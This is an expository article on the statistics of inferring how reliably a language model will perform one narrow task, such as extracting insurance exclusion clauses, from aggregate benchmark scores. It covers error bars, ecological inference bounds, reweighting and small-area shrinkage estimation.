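# Estimating How Reliably a Model Will Do One Task from Its Aggregate Evaluation Scores

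## Headline scores, local tasks and the basic statistics

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or assignments, known as items, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a new model on one or more benchmarks and publish its average success rate over all the items, the headline score (S). Companies considering the model use this score to judge how well it will do their own work, which is usually far narrower than the benchmark. For example, an insurer wants a model to extract exclusion clauses, the passages of a policy that list what the insurer will not pay for. The model's headline score is 85%, but when staff test it on 20 of the company's own policies, it gets 14 right (70%). Should the insurer expect 85%, 70% or some other figure on the thousands of policies still to come?

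A headline score is an average over items that someone else chose, in proportions that someone else chose. Suppose a benchmark covers several tasks, meaning kinds of work that each include many possible items. If task t makes up a share w_t of the benchmark and the model succeeds on a share p_t of that task's items, then

S = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_k p_k.

The insurer needs the success rate for one task, which may not be included in the sum. Its target distribution is the mix of policies it will feed to the model, with their own lengths, layouts and drafting styles. The per-task success rate (p) is the share of items from that distribution that the model gets right, and this is what "reliability" primarily means to a deployer.

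### Three accuracies

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3), which separates two readings of a benchmark score. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of items and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set, and the insurer's p is different from both.

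Whether the right target is performance on a fixed set of problems or on a wider population depends on the question. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed set as the right target when reporting a result on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing an item bank. In these cases, repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so the differences between them add no uncertainty. If the problems instead represent a wider population, the choice of problems is also a source of error.

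Keller and colleagues analyzed results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So one model can have a significant lead on the published questions without the data showing that it would also lead on a new set of similar questions.

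In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. An interval computed by pooling each model's 495 runs was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed 99. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

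Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would not be enough for the insurer, because "similar items" means items similar to the benchmark's. *Can We Count on LLMs?*, a study of GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting the entries in a list, found that trivial changes to the wording of the prompt or the make-up of the inputs shifted accuracy by far more than chance could explain. The insurer's prompt and documents are therefore part of the task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance for deployers as well as developers, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

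### Sampling error

Published error bars mostly describe sampling error, the part of an estimate's error that comes from having tested only some of the items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard treatment for language models. It regards the benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If a model answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability S, the result for one question has variance S(1 − S). An average over n independent questions has one nth of that variance, and its square root is the standard error:

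SE = √( S(1 − S) / n ).

A headline score of 85% on 2,000 items has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 83.4% to 86.6%.

That interval indicates how much the score would vary if another 2,000 items were drawn in the same way. It would be just as narrow whether the model got 99% or 40% of exclusion clauses right.

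For the insurer's own trial, with n = 20 and a success rate of 70%, the same formula gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true rate on exclusion clauses were 85%, a trial of this size would still produce 14 or fewer successes about 7% of the time. The trial is therefore some evidence that the true rate is below 85%, but it is too small to establish that.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, after allowing for questions that share a passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of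 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. A quoted error of 0.8 points can therefore be too small even for generalized accuracy. Similarly, if the insurer's 20 policies all follow one standard wording, they amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests.

### Between-task spread

The insurer lacks a measure of how much this model's success rate varies from task to task. That measure is the between-task spread (tau), the standard deviation of one model's true success rates across tasks. A score of 85% would be a good guide to most tasks if tau were 2 points, but a poor guide to any one task if tau were 15 points.

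A narrow interval around a headline score does not mean that tau is small. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 89.7%, yet results varied widely across the 18 disciplines, much more than between numerical and non-numerical questions or between subjective and objective ones. The 88.4% also includes partial credit. When Patel and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it met every criterion, the same model scored 49.6% on the same questions. This stricter score is more relevant to an insurer that needs a model to find every exclusion in a policy.

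Contract extraction is closer to the insurer's work. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had six models extract 26 kinds of information from 24 public contracts that lawyers had labelled. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted answers that are right with the share of labelled answers that the model found. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall F1 of 0.82, but its F1 for individual fields ranged from 0.48 for the annual contract value to 1.00 for the notice period for renewal. Its scores differed even between the two fields that sound much like the insurer's task. It scored 0.96 for exclusions from liability, where it picked from a fixed list of options, and 0.81 for limitations of liability, where it had to find the passage.

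Some of that range is noise, since there were only about 20 labels per field. The observed variance across tasks is approximately tau² plus the average sampling variance, so the noise can be roughly subtracted. The 26 scores for Claude Opus 4.6 have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. If F1 is treated as a plain success rate, 20 labels at 80% success give a standard error of about 9 points. Then tau is about √(12.6² − 9²), or 9 points. This estimate is crude, and the study is small. Its authors also work for the company behind the winning model, though that conflict of interest matters little for the spread within a competitor's results.

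Better data from software tasks give a similar answer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu analysed 129 publicly submitted systems on it. In the median system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Because variance is in squared units, even this small share can correspond to a sizeable spread in success rates. For a system that solves 70% of the tasks, the total variance per item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 3.4% of that corresponds to a standard deviation between repositories of about 8 percentage points.

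If the insurer's task were a random draw from the benchmark's tasks and tau were 9 points, the typical error in using the 85% score, S, as a guess for p would be √(0.8² + 9²), or about 9 points. Doubling the benchmark to 4,000 items would cut the sampling error from 0.8 to 0.6 points but leave the total at about 9, so more public testing of the same kind would barely improve the insurer's estimate.

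Tau also depends on how finely one divides the work. If each template in GSM-Symbolic counts as a task, differences between templates explain about three quarters of the variance in success, so success on a narrow task can be far from the average even when broad categories look alike. Another complication is that the insurer's task was not chosen at random. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested three models on judging 58 claim scenarios against insurance contracts. The three most complex contracts were all among the five most error-prone for most of the models, and the models frequently treated the absence of a relevant clause as a reason to deny the claim. An insurer that mainly sells complicated policies would therefore expect a higher error rate than the average across contracts.

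The weights w_t also matter. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters of similar items and measured how evenly 36 open models performed across the clusters. The average was a fair summary of performance on some benchmarks but not on others. Pruning the over-represented clusters hardly changed scores on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) but substantially shifted scores on PubMedQA (questions about medical research), often by more than chance would explain. On a benchmark like PubMedQA, the headline score depends partly on how many items of each kind its makers happened to collect. Developers already have the per-task results behind their averages, and publishing them would help deployers more than reporting S more precisely.

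### Success across items and consistency on one item

People also call a system "reliable" if it does the same thing each time. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so each item i has its own success probability p_i. Suppose two models both score 85% on the insurer's policies. The first reads 85% of the policies correctly on every run and the other 15% incorrectly on every run. The second has an 85% chance of reading each policy correctly on any run. They have the same p but require different precautions. Rerunning the first model is pointless, and the insurer would do better to learn which policies it misreads. With the second, if the runs are independent, a majority vote over five runs would be right about 97% of the time.

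For right-or-wrong items, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

S(1 − S) = variance of p_i across items + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first part is the between-question component and the second is the within-question component. NIST illustrates the split with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each Penguins question than on each Fallacies question, but their results varied more from one Penguins question to the next. The formula implies the same trade-off for any single model whose average is fixed, so one component can be larger only if the other is smaller.

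A model's consistency seems to depend on the kind of work. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step assignments with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They ran 15 models five times on each assignment and scored consistency as (2p_i − 1)², where p_i is the model's success rate on assignment i. The score is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across all the models, even at the setting that minimises randomness in the output. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency.) Extracting a clause in one step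 is probably more like the programming problems than the agents' assignments, though the insurer can check this by running a few policies several times.

Such repeats add much less information than new policies would. Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%. If the insurer ran each of its 20 policies five times, and the runs were as similar as those Zhou and colleagues measured, the 100 graded answers would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

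Several kinds of evidence help show how much more accurately the insurer can estimate p. Mathematical derivation gives the limits that a headline score alone places on a task's success rate. In resampling experiments, researchers hide most of a known set of results and try to recover it from the rest. This shows how well methods work with few tests, including methods that borrow data from related tasks. Tests on held-out models show whether patterns from older models carry over to a new one. Public scoreboards show how closely success on one benchmark follows success on another. Distribution-free guarantees provide intervals with a known error rate, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones in a precise sense. Only field results can show whether a success rate measured before deployment holds up in use.

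## What follows from an aggregate score alone

Even if the insurer knows only the headline score and roughly how much of the benchmark resembles its own work, simple algebra rules out some values of p. Let exclusion clauses make up a share w of the benchmark, and let r be the model's average success rate on everything else. Then

S = w p + (1 − w) r, which rearranges to p = (S − (1 − w) r) / w.

The insurer does not know r, but r must lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible p comes from r = 1 and the highest from r = 0. Since p is also a proportion,

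max(0, (S − (1 − w)) / w) ≤ p ≤ min(1, S / w).

Counting failures gives the lower bound. On a benchmark of 2,000 items, a score of 85% means 300 failures, and at worst all 300 are on items about exclusion clauses. If 1,000 items concern exclusion clauses, the model got at least 700 of them right, or 70%. If only 300 do, the model may have failed all of them.

| Share of the benchmark (w) | Lowest possible p | Highest possible p |
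|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 83% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.15 or less | 0% | 100% |

Few benchmarks devote even 15% of their items to one narrow task. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 items in 57 subjects, so an average subject makes up about 1.8% of the test. A model could get every item in such a subject wrong and still have any overall score up to roughly 98.2%. At S = 99%, however, its success rate must be at least 93% on a task with 15% of the items and at least 80% on a task with 5% of them.

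The bounds are exact for the benchmark's own items. For new items of the same kind, the lower bound inherits the sampling error in S, multiplied by 1/w. With w = 0.3, an error of 0.8 points in S becomes 2.7 points in the bound.

### Ecological inference and the ecological fallacy

Social scientists worked out these bounds before language models existed. Election returns give the turnout in each precinct and the census gives its ethnic make-up, but neither shows what share of each group voted. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) defines ecological inference as using such aggregate data to infer how individuals behave. "Ecological" here refers to statistics about an area. In the insurer's case, the benchmark corresponds to the precinct and its tasks correspond to the groups of voters.

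The sociologists Duncan and Davis published the method of bounds in 1953, and *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces their example. In 1940 Chicago had 409,853 employed women, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Even if every nonwhite woman worked in domestic service, 6,073 white women must have done so too. The rate for white women was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the rate for nonwhite women could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Similarly, a model's aggregate score on a broad benchmark can leave its success rate on a narrow task anywhere from 0% to 100%.

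King gave general formulas for the bounds and showed that data on smaller units tighten them. Suppose exclusion clauses make up 30% of a benchmark on which the model scores 85%, so that p is at least 50%. The developer then publishes separate scores from the same test run, 80% for the first half of the benchmark, which contains all the exclusion clauses, and 90% for the second half. Exclusion clauses make up 60% of the first half, so p must be at least (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 67%.

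The ecological fallacy is to assume that what holds for a group also holds for its members. Robinson (1950) gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Across nine regions of the United States in 1930, the correlation between the percentage of people born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.619. Across individual people it was +0.118, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The signs can differ if immigrants tend to live in regions where other people are more literate. The totals for each region are not enough to determine the individual correlation, because many different sets of individual outcomes add up to the same totals.

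A deployer commits the simplest version of this fallacy by reading 85% as the chance of success on each kind of document. A less obvious version, closer to Robinson's example, is to conclude that a model is good at contract questions because it scores higher on benchmarks that contain more of them. The model may still be poor at contract questions, because the other questions on those benchmarks may be easier.

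Stronger assumptions give narrower answers. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman set out the conditions under which a regression across areas recovers the rate for each group, mainly that a group behaves the same way in every area. The insurer could likewise regress a model's scores on many benchmarks against each benchmark's share of contract items, but this would work only if the model were equally good at contract items on all of them. Cho and Manski point out that a method that gives a single figure relies on strong assumptions, and that the figure will mislead if they are wrong. For a long time, researchers also had only about a dozen data sets with known answers for checking such methods, until *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* brought together 8,430.

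In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) assume only the direction of certain differences. They used county data to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They assumed that any difference between the parties within a county runs in the same direction as the difference between heavily Democratic and heavily Republican counties. Their range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds, and it excluded zero. Individual records for about a million people supported the assumption.

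The insurer can do something similar with its 20 test results, which are some evidence that the model does no better on exclusion clauses than on the rest of the benchmark. If that is true, p cannot exceed S, and with w = 0.3 the range shrinks from 50–100% to 50–85%. But when w is below 0.15, the range is still 0–85%, so the insurer needs a different kind of assumption for most narrow tasks.

### The range for a new task from the same family

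The bounds allow for the worst case, in which every failure falls on the insurer's task. That would be unlikely if the task came from the same family as the benchmark's tasks. If the task is drawn at random from that family, with each task's chance proportional to its share of the benchmark, the failure rate limits how likely a low p is. Tasks on which the model succeeds half the time or less can make up at most 30% of the benchmark, because a larger share would by itself push the failure rate above 15%. The chance that p is 50% or lower is therefore at most 30%.

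The between-task spread (tau) narrows this much further. If success rates across tasks follow a roughly normal curve, about 95% of tasks lie within two standard deviations of the average:

p is probably between S − 2 tau and S + 2 tau.

With S = 85% and a spread of 10 points, the model's score on a new task falls between 65% and 100%, after capping the range at 100%. With a spread of 3 points, it falls between 79% and 91%. Only the second range might be enough to approve a model for a task that requires 75%.

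The family's average is also uncertain if the benchmark contains only a few tasks. With k equally weighted tasks, the relevant spread grows from tau to tau × √(1 + 1/k). If tau is 10 points and there are five tasks, the spread is about 11 points, so the uncertainty in the average matters less than tau.

Assuming that task scores follow a normal curve is a bigger weakness. A model that averages 85% can score at most 15 points above its average on any task but up to 85 points below it, so its worst tasks can lie much further from the average than its best ones. Under a normal curve, about 2% of tasks lie more than two standard deviations below the average. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the share could be as high as 20%.

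Near the ceiling, it is better to calculate the range on the logit scale. The logit of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. It has no upper or lower limit, so a range calculated in logits and converted back always stays between 0% and 100%. A normal curve in logits, chosen to have an average of 85% and a spread of 10 points after conversion, gives a range of about 59% to 97% for a new task. The plain calculation gave 65% to 100%, which was too optimistic at both ends. With a spread of 3 points, the logit range is 78% to 90%, almost the same as before.

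Logits also make it easier to apply one model's spread to another. A model that averages 95% cannot score 10 points above its average on any task. If it has the same spread in logits as the 85% model, its spread in percentage points is only about 4. Whether the spread in logits stays the same as models improve is an empirical question, but a constant spread in logits is at least possible at every average score, unlike a constant spread in points.

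All of this assumes that the task is typical of its family. If the insurer sells unusually complicated policies, both the centre and the width of the range are wrong.

### Reweighting by category

An average depends on what one counts. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average length weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Gans argues from this that users meet a model's weak areas more often than an average suggests. The argument holds only if the benchmark counts weak and strong areas equally while users spend more time in the weak ones. A benchmark that sampled work in the same proportions as users would not have this bias.

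If the developer publishes scores by category, a deployer can correct for the difference in mix. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, keeps the target distribution separate from the sampling scheme, which determines where the data come from. With q_j as category j's share of the deployer's work and p_j as the model's score on it,

reweighted score = q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_J p_J.

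Suppose the benchmark consists of standard printed policies, amended policies and bespoke policies, as follows:

| Category | Model's score | Share of benchmark | Share of insurer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Amended | 76% | 25% | 30% |
| Bespoke | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 85% | 72% |

A difference in the mix of categories could therefore account for most of the gap between the headline score and the insurer's 14 out of 20. The reweighted score is less precise than the headline score, because it relies most on the category with the fewest items. On a benchmark of 2,000 items, its standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the headline score.

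Reweighting matters less when the two mixes are similar. The change in the aggregate score is at most the share of work that moves between categories times the gap between the best and worst category scores. In the insurer's case, 40% of the work moves and the gap is 35 points, so the limit is 14 points. The actual change is 13. If only 10% of the work moved, the limit would be 3.5 points.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses average scores because results for individual items are unavailable for many benchmarks. Without item-level results, a deployer can use only the categories that the developer chose to report.

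*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2026) formally states the two conditions for reweighting. Every category of input that occurs in deployment must also occur in the benchmark, and the model's success rate within each category must be the same in both. Each benchmark item is then weighted by its category's share in deployment divided by that category's share in the benchmark. For the bespoke policies above, that ratio is 0.50 / 0.15, or 3.3. Survey statisticians use the same idea, called post-stratification, to correct samples that contain too few of some groups. The paper supports the reweighting only with theory, because its experiments concern the scores for separate categories.

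The first condition fails if the insurer handles documents that the benchmark lacks, such as policies with handwritten amendments. Suppose these make up 20% of its work and the rest has the mix in the table. The covered 80% contributes 0.8 × 72%, or about 57 points. The handwritten policies could add from 0 to 20 points, so p lies between 57% and 77%. After reweighting, the range of possible values is as wide as the uncovered share, and only local tests or an assumption about similar documents can narrow it.

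The second condition can fail even when the category names match. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of a law firm whose lawyers review research memos drafted by an AI tool. After review, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 about reasonable notice. A published score for employment law might combine the two, and the combined defect rate of 4.75% would be wrong for both. A firm that worked mainly on reasonable notice would have about twice as many defects as it expected from that rate.

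Stable averages can also hide changes within a category. Reynolds examined released data from 32 comparisons in which researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark items. The median change in the average score was under 1 point, but the median size of the change on individual items was nearly 7 points. Some of that change is probably random variation between runs. Still, an insurer whose policies arrive with pages of irrelevant correspondence could not conclude from a stable average that the model's performance on those documents is unaffected.

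### Changed inputs and changed right answers

Local success can differ from benchmark success because the inputs differ or because what counts as a correct answer differs. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. For example, the insurer's bespoke policies may be longer than the benchmark's, and the model may do worse on them even though the standard for a correct answer is the same. Using finer categories, such as long and short bespoke policies, can correct for this if the benchmark contains enough of each.

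Concept shift is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. Suppose the benchmark's labellers did not count a cap on payments as an exclusion, but the insurer does. The same output for the same policy would then be right on the benchmark and wrong at the insurer. If 10% of policies contain such a cap, p could be up to 10 points lower than the reweighted score, and no choice of weights would reveal the difference.

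Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put both kinds of shift into one inequality. For a fixed model that gives yes-or-no answers,

local error ≤ benchmark error + d + c.

Here d is the difference between the two distributions of inputs, measured as twice the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The term c is the average disagreement between the two rules for what counts as right, calculated on whichever distribution gives the smaller average.

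The same reasoning applies to right-or-wrong marking, though the resulting bound is weak. In the insurer's example, the share of amended and bespoke policies is 40 percentage points higher in the insurer's work than in the benchmark, so d = 0.80 if the policies within each category are alike. If the insurer and the benchmark agree on the right answers, the bound on local error is 0.15 + 0.80, or 95%. This guarantees only that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time, whereas reweighting gave 72%. Halving d is valid for errors between 0 and 1, but it raises the guarantee only to 45%. The bound is loose because it ignores the category scores and allows the model's errors to fall on whichever policies are most overrepresented in the insurer's work relative to the benchmark.

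Ben-David and colleagues also note that nobody can estimate d accurately from a finite sample without further restrictions. Their second bound replaces d with a measure based on how well a classifier from a limited family can tell the two sets of inputs apart. The insurer could train a simple classifier to separate its unlabelled policies from the benchmark's documents. If the classifier does this easily, the inputs differ systematically, though perhaps not in a way that affects the model's success.

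The second bound also has a term for the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on both sets. That term is large when the correct answers on the two sets conflict, and estimating it requires labelled local cases. The insurer can therefore use unlabelled documents to detect covariate shift but not concept shift, which is a strong reason to have its own staff mark at least some outputs. The inequality also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both places. If the insurer changes the prompt or adds a search tool, it is in effect testing a different system.

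Conformal prediction also uses weights for covariate shift to adjust the width of its intervals. Field results show how often such shifts occur.

### When the headline score is enough

The headline score is a direct estimate of how reliably the model will do a deployer's work if the deployer's mix of work matches the benchmark's, the same answers count as correct, and the deployer runs the model in the same way. These conditions are most likely to hold for an organisation that built the benchmark from its own records. The mix does not need to match if the model scores about the same in every category and the categories cover all the deployer's work.

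A sufficiently high score can also be enough for a task that is only part of the benchmark. For the lower bound to reach a required success rate R, the headline score must be at least

1 − w (1 − R).

If the insurer requires 90% on exclusion clauses and these make up 30% of the benchmark, an aggregate score of 97% guarantees that the model meets the requirement on the benchmark's own items. If they make up 2%, the aggregate score must be 99.8%. For a task from the same family, a less demanding test is whether S − 2 tau is above R, using the logit version when scores are near the ceiling.

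That test needs a value for tau, which S barely restricts. A model with 85% success on every task has a tau of zero. A model that succeeds on every item in tasks that make up 85% of the benchmark, and fails on every item in the rest, has the same score but a tau of √(0.85 × 0.15), or about 36 percentage points. Every value in between is also possible, and finding the right one requires results from separate tasks.

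## Small-area estimation: borrowing evidence from related tasks

Statistical agencies face a version of the insurer's problem. A national survey can measure a country's average income precisely while reaching only a handful of households in any one town. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a way to estimate income in small places from US census data. They predicted each place's income from other facts about it, then averaged the prediction with the place's own survey result, giving the survey result less weight where it was less precise. Statisticians call this small-area estimation. An "area" can be any subgroup with few observations, including a task on which a deployer has run only 20 tests.

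Fay and Herriot were extending a result that Willard James and Charles Stein had published in 1961. Take averages for d different quantities (three or more), each with the same sampling variance v, and choose any fixed value. Now move every average towards that value by multiplying its distance from it by

1 − (d − 2) v / (sum of the squared distances).

This adjustment, called shrinkage, lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true quantities are. The gain is largest when the true quantities are close to the chosen value. James and Stein's formula shrinks every average by the same proportion, while Fay and Herriot's method shrinks noisier averages more, so it works when one task has 20 results and another has 2,000.

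### Three estimates of one success rate

The insurer's direct estimate is the plain average of its local tests, 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the 20 policies are a random sample of its work, this estimate has no systematic error, but its standard error is 10 percentage points.

A regression estimate predicts the success rate from the model's results on related tasks, using any available features of the tasks. With no features, the prediction is the model's average, 85%. This average has very little sampling error, but it is off by the difference between the model's true success rate on exclusion clauses and its success rate on the average task.

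The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two:

combined = g × direct + (1 − g) × prediction, where g = tau² / (tau² + v).

Here v is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and g is the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the weighted average. The direct estimate has an expected squared error of v, and the prediction has one of tau². Since the two errors are independent, the weighted average has an expected squared error of g²v + (1 − g)²tau².

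Suppose tau is 10 points, close to the 9 points estimated earlier from the contract-extraction scores. The sampling variance v is 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105 and tau² is 0.01, so g = 0.01 / 0.0205 = 0.49. The combined estimate is 0.49 × 70% + 0.51 × 85%, or 78%. Its standard error is √(g × v), or 7 points instead of 10. The 95% interval narrows from 50–90% to about 64–92%.

The result depends heavily on tau:

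| tau | Weight on the local tests | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.08 | 84% | 3 points |
| 10 points | 0.49 | 78% | 7 points |
| 20 points | 0.79 | 73% | 9 points |

If the insurer requires 75%, the same 14 out of 20 could support either decision.

The formula also fails when a small test gives an extreme result. If the model had got all 20 policies right, the estimated sampling variance would be 1 × 0 / 20 = 0. The formula would then give all the weight to the local tests, and the estimate would be 100% with no error. One remedy is to use an average variance from all the tasks. Another is the beta-binomial model, which treats a model's success rates as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan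 and Casleton, 2024) applies it to accuracy across several tasks. A beta distribution with a mean of 85% and a spread of 10 points has the same effect as adding 11.75 imaginary tests, 10 of them correct, to the real ones. The insurer's 14 out of 20 then gives 24 / 31.75, or 76%, and a perfect 20 out of 20 would give 94%.

If an analyst is too confident in the prior assumptions, the imaginary tests can outweigh the real ones. In an invented example, Longjohn and colleagues gave the better of two models an expected success rate of 52.5% and the other 50%, each worth about 4,000 imaginary tests. The beta-binomial model correctly detected which was better, while a method without prior information did not, but the beta-binomial model's prior had already assumed that result.

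### Estimating tau from other tasks

The local tests determine v, but tau has to come from other tasks. As with the contract-extraction scores, the calculation subtracts sampling noise from the observed differences:

tau² ≈ average over tasks of [(observed − predicted)² − sampling variance],

with a negative result counted as zero. If the predictions use features of the tasks, tau in this formula means the spread that the features leave unexplained, which is smaller when the features are informative.

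Suppose the insurer has already tested the same model on eight other extraction tasks, such as finding deductibles and renewal dates, using 50 policies for each task. The scores are 94%, 70%, 88%, 68%, 96%, 86%, 74% and 98%. The average squared gap from 85% is 127 squared points, and sampling noise accounts for 24 of them. That leaves 103, and tau is the square root, about 10 points.

Eight tasks give only a rough estimate of tau. If the gaps follow a normal curve, a 95% interval for tau runs from about 6 to 21 points, and the combined estimate for exclusion clauses falls from 81% to 73% across that range. The standard error of 7 points does not include this uncertainty. A fully Bayesian analysis includes it by averaging over the plausible values of tau. This also avoids the case where noise produces an estimate of zero for tau and the formula gives the local tests no weight.

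### Tests on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran the first extensive test of these estimators on language models. They used 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, medical exam questions and part of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. When a dataset wasn't already divided into topics, they clustered similar questions into groups. They tested four small open models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-3-Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B.

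To test the estimates, the researchers treated a model's score on all the questions in each topic as its true success rate. They then drew a small sample of those questions, computed the direct, regression and combined estimates from it, and measured how far each was from that rate. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset.

The combined estimate's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression estimate's. A 30% cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error, measured in percentage points, by only about 16%. Its 95% intervals were 20% narrower than the direct estimate's, and in most cases they contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

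In a further experiment, Fogliato and colleagues gave every topic the same number of questions. The figures below are median squared errors relative to the direct estimate, so a figure below 1 is an improvement:

| Questions per topic | Regression estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 20 questions per topic, as in the insurer's trial, combining the estimates cut the squared error by 16%. The insurer's calculation implied a cut of about half, since the ratio of the two squared errors equals the weight g. The actual cut was probably smaller because the small models' scores varied by more than 10 points from topic to topic, which leaves less to gain from borrowing. Errors in the fitted regression would also reduce the gain. The insurer should therefore be wary of the improvement the formula predicts until it has a good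 estimate of tau.

Combining can even make estimates slightly worse. On BIG-bench tasks that required written answers, most topics had so many questions that the direct estimates were already very accurate, and the combined estimate had a 60% higher squared error (0.0016 versus 0.0010).

Fogliato and colleagues also tried removing groups of features from the regression. Removing the model's identity or its stated confidence worsened the estimates most, while removing the features that described the tasks, including numerical summaries of the questions' text, made little difference. The regression predicted roughly the same success rate for every task a given model attempted. In effect, the method shrank each topic's score towards the model's own average, which a deployer can do with only the headline score. The method worked almost as well when the researchers analysed each model separately,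 so the insurer would not need results from other models either.

### Better predictions from cheap grades

Later work has looked for predictions that differ usefully from task to task. Much of it uses proxy scores, which are cheap, imperfect grades or predictions for individual items, such as another model's judgement of each answer. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average proxy score with a small number of true grades:

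estimate = average proxy score over all items + average of (true grade − proxy score) over the tested items.

Suppose a second model judges the extractions from all of the insurer's policies and passes 78% of them. On the 20 policies that staff also checked, the model passes 15 and the staff pass 14. The model's pass rate there is 5 points too high, so we subtract 5 points from 78% to get a corrected estimate of 73%. If the model usually agrees with the staff, this estimate has less sampling error than the 70% from the staff's checks alone.

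*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines this correction with shrinkage. The method corrects the proxy scores within each task, then shrinks the result towards a value based on the same proxy scores.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) feeds corrected estimates of this kind into a Fay–Herriot model. It tests the method on Microsoft phi-4's results for 34 types of task from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of models answered the same questions. Each estimate used a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per task. The direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them towards a common average barely helped, but adding a good proxy score and grouping related tasks reduced the error to 5.9 points. The intervals still contained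 the true values 93% to 95% of the time.

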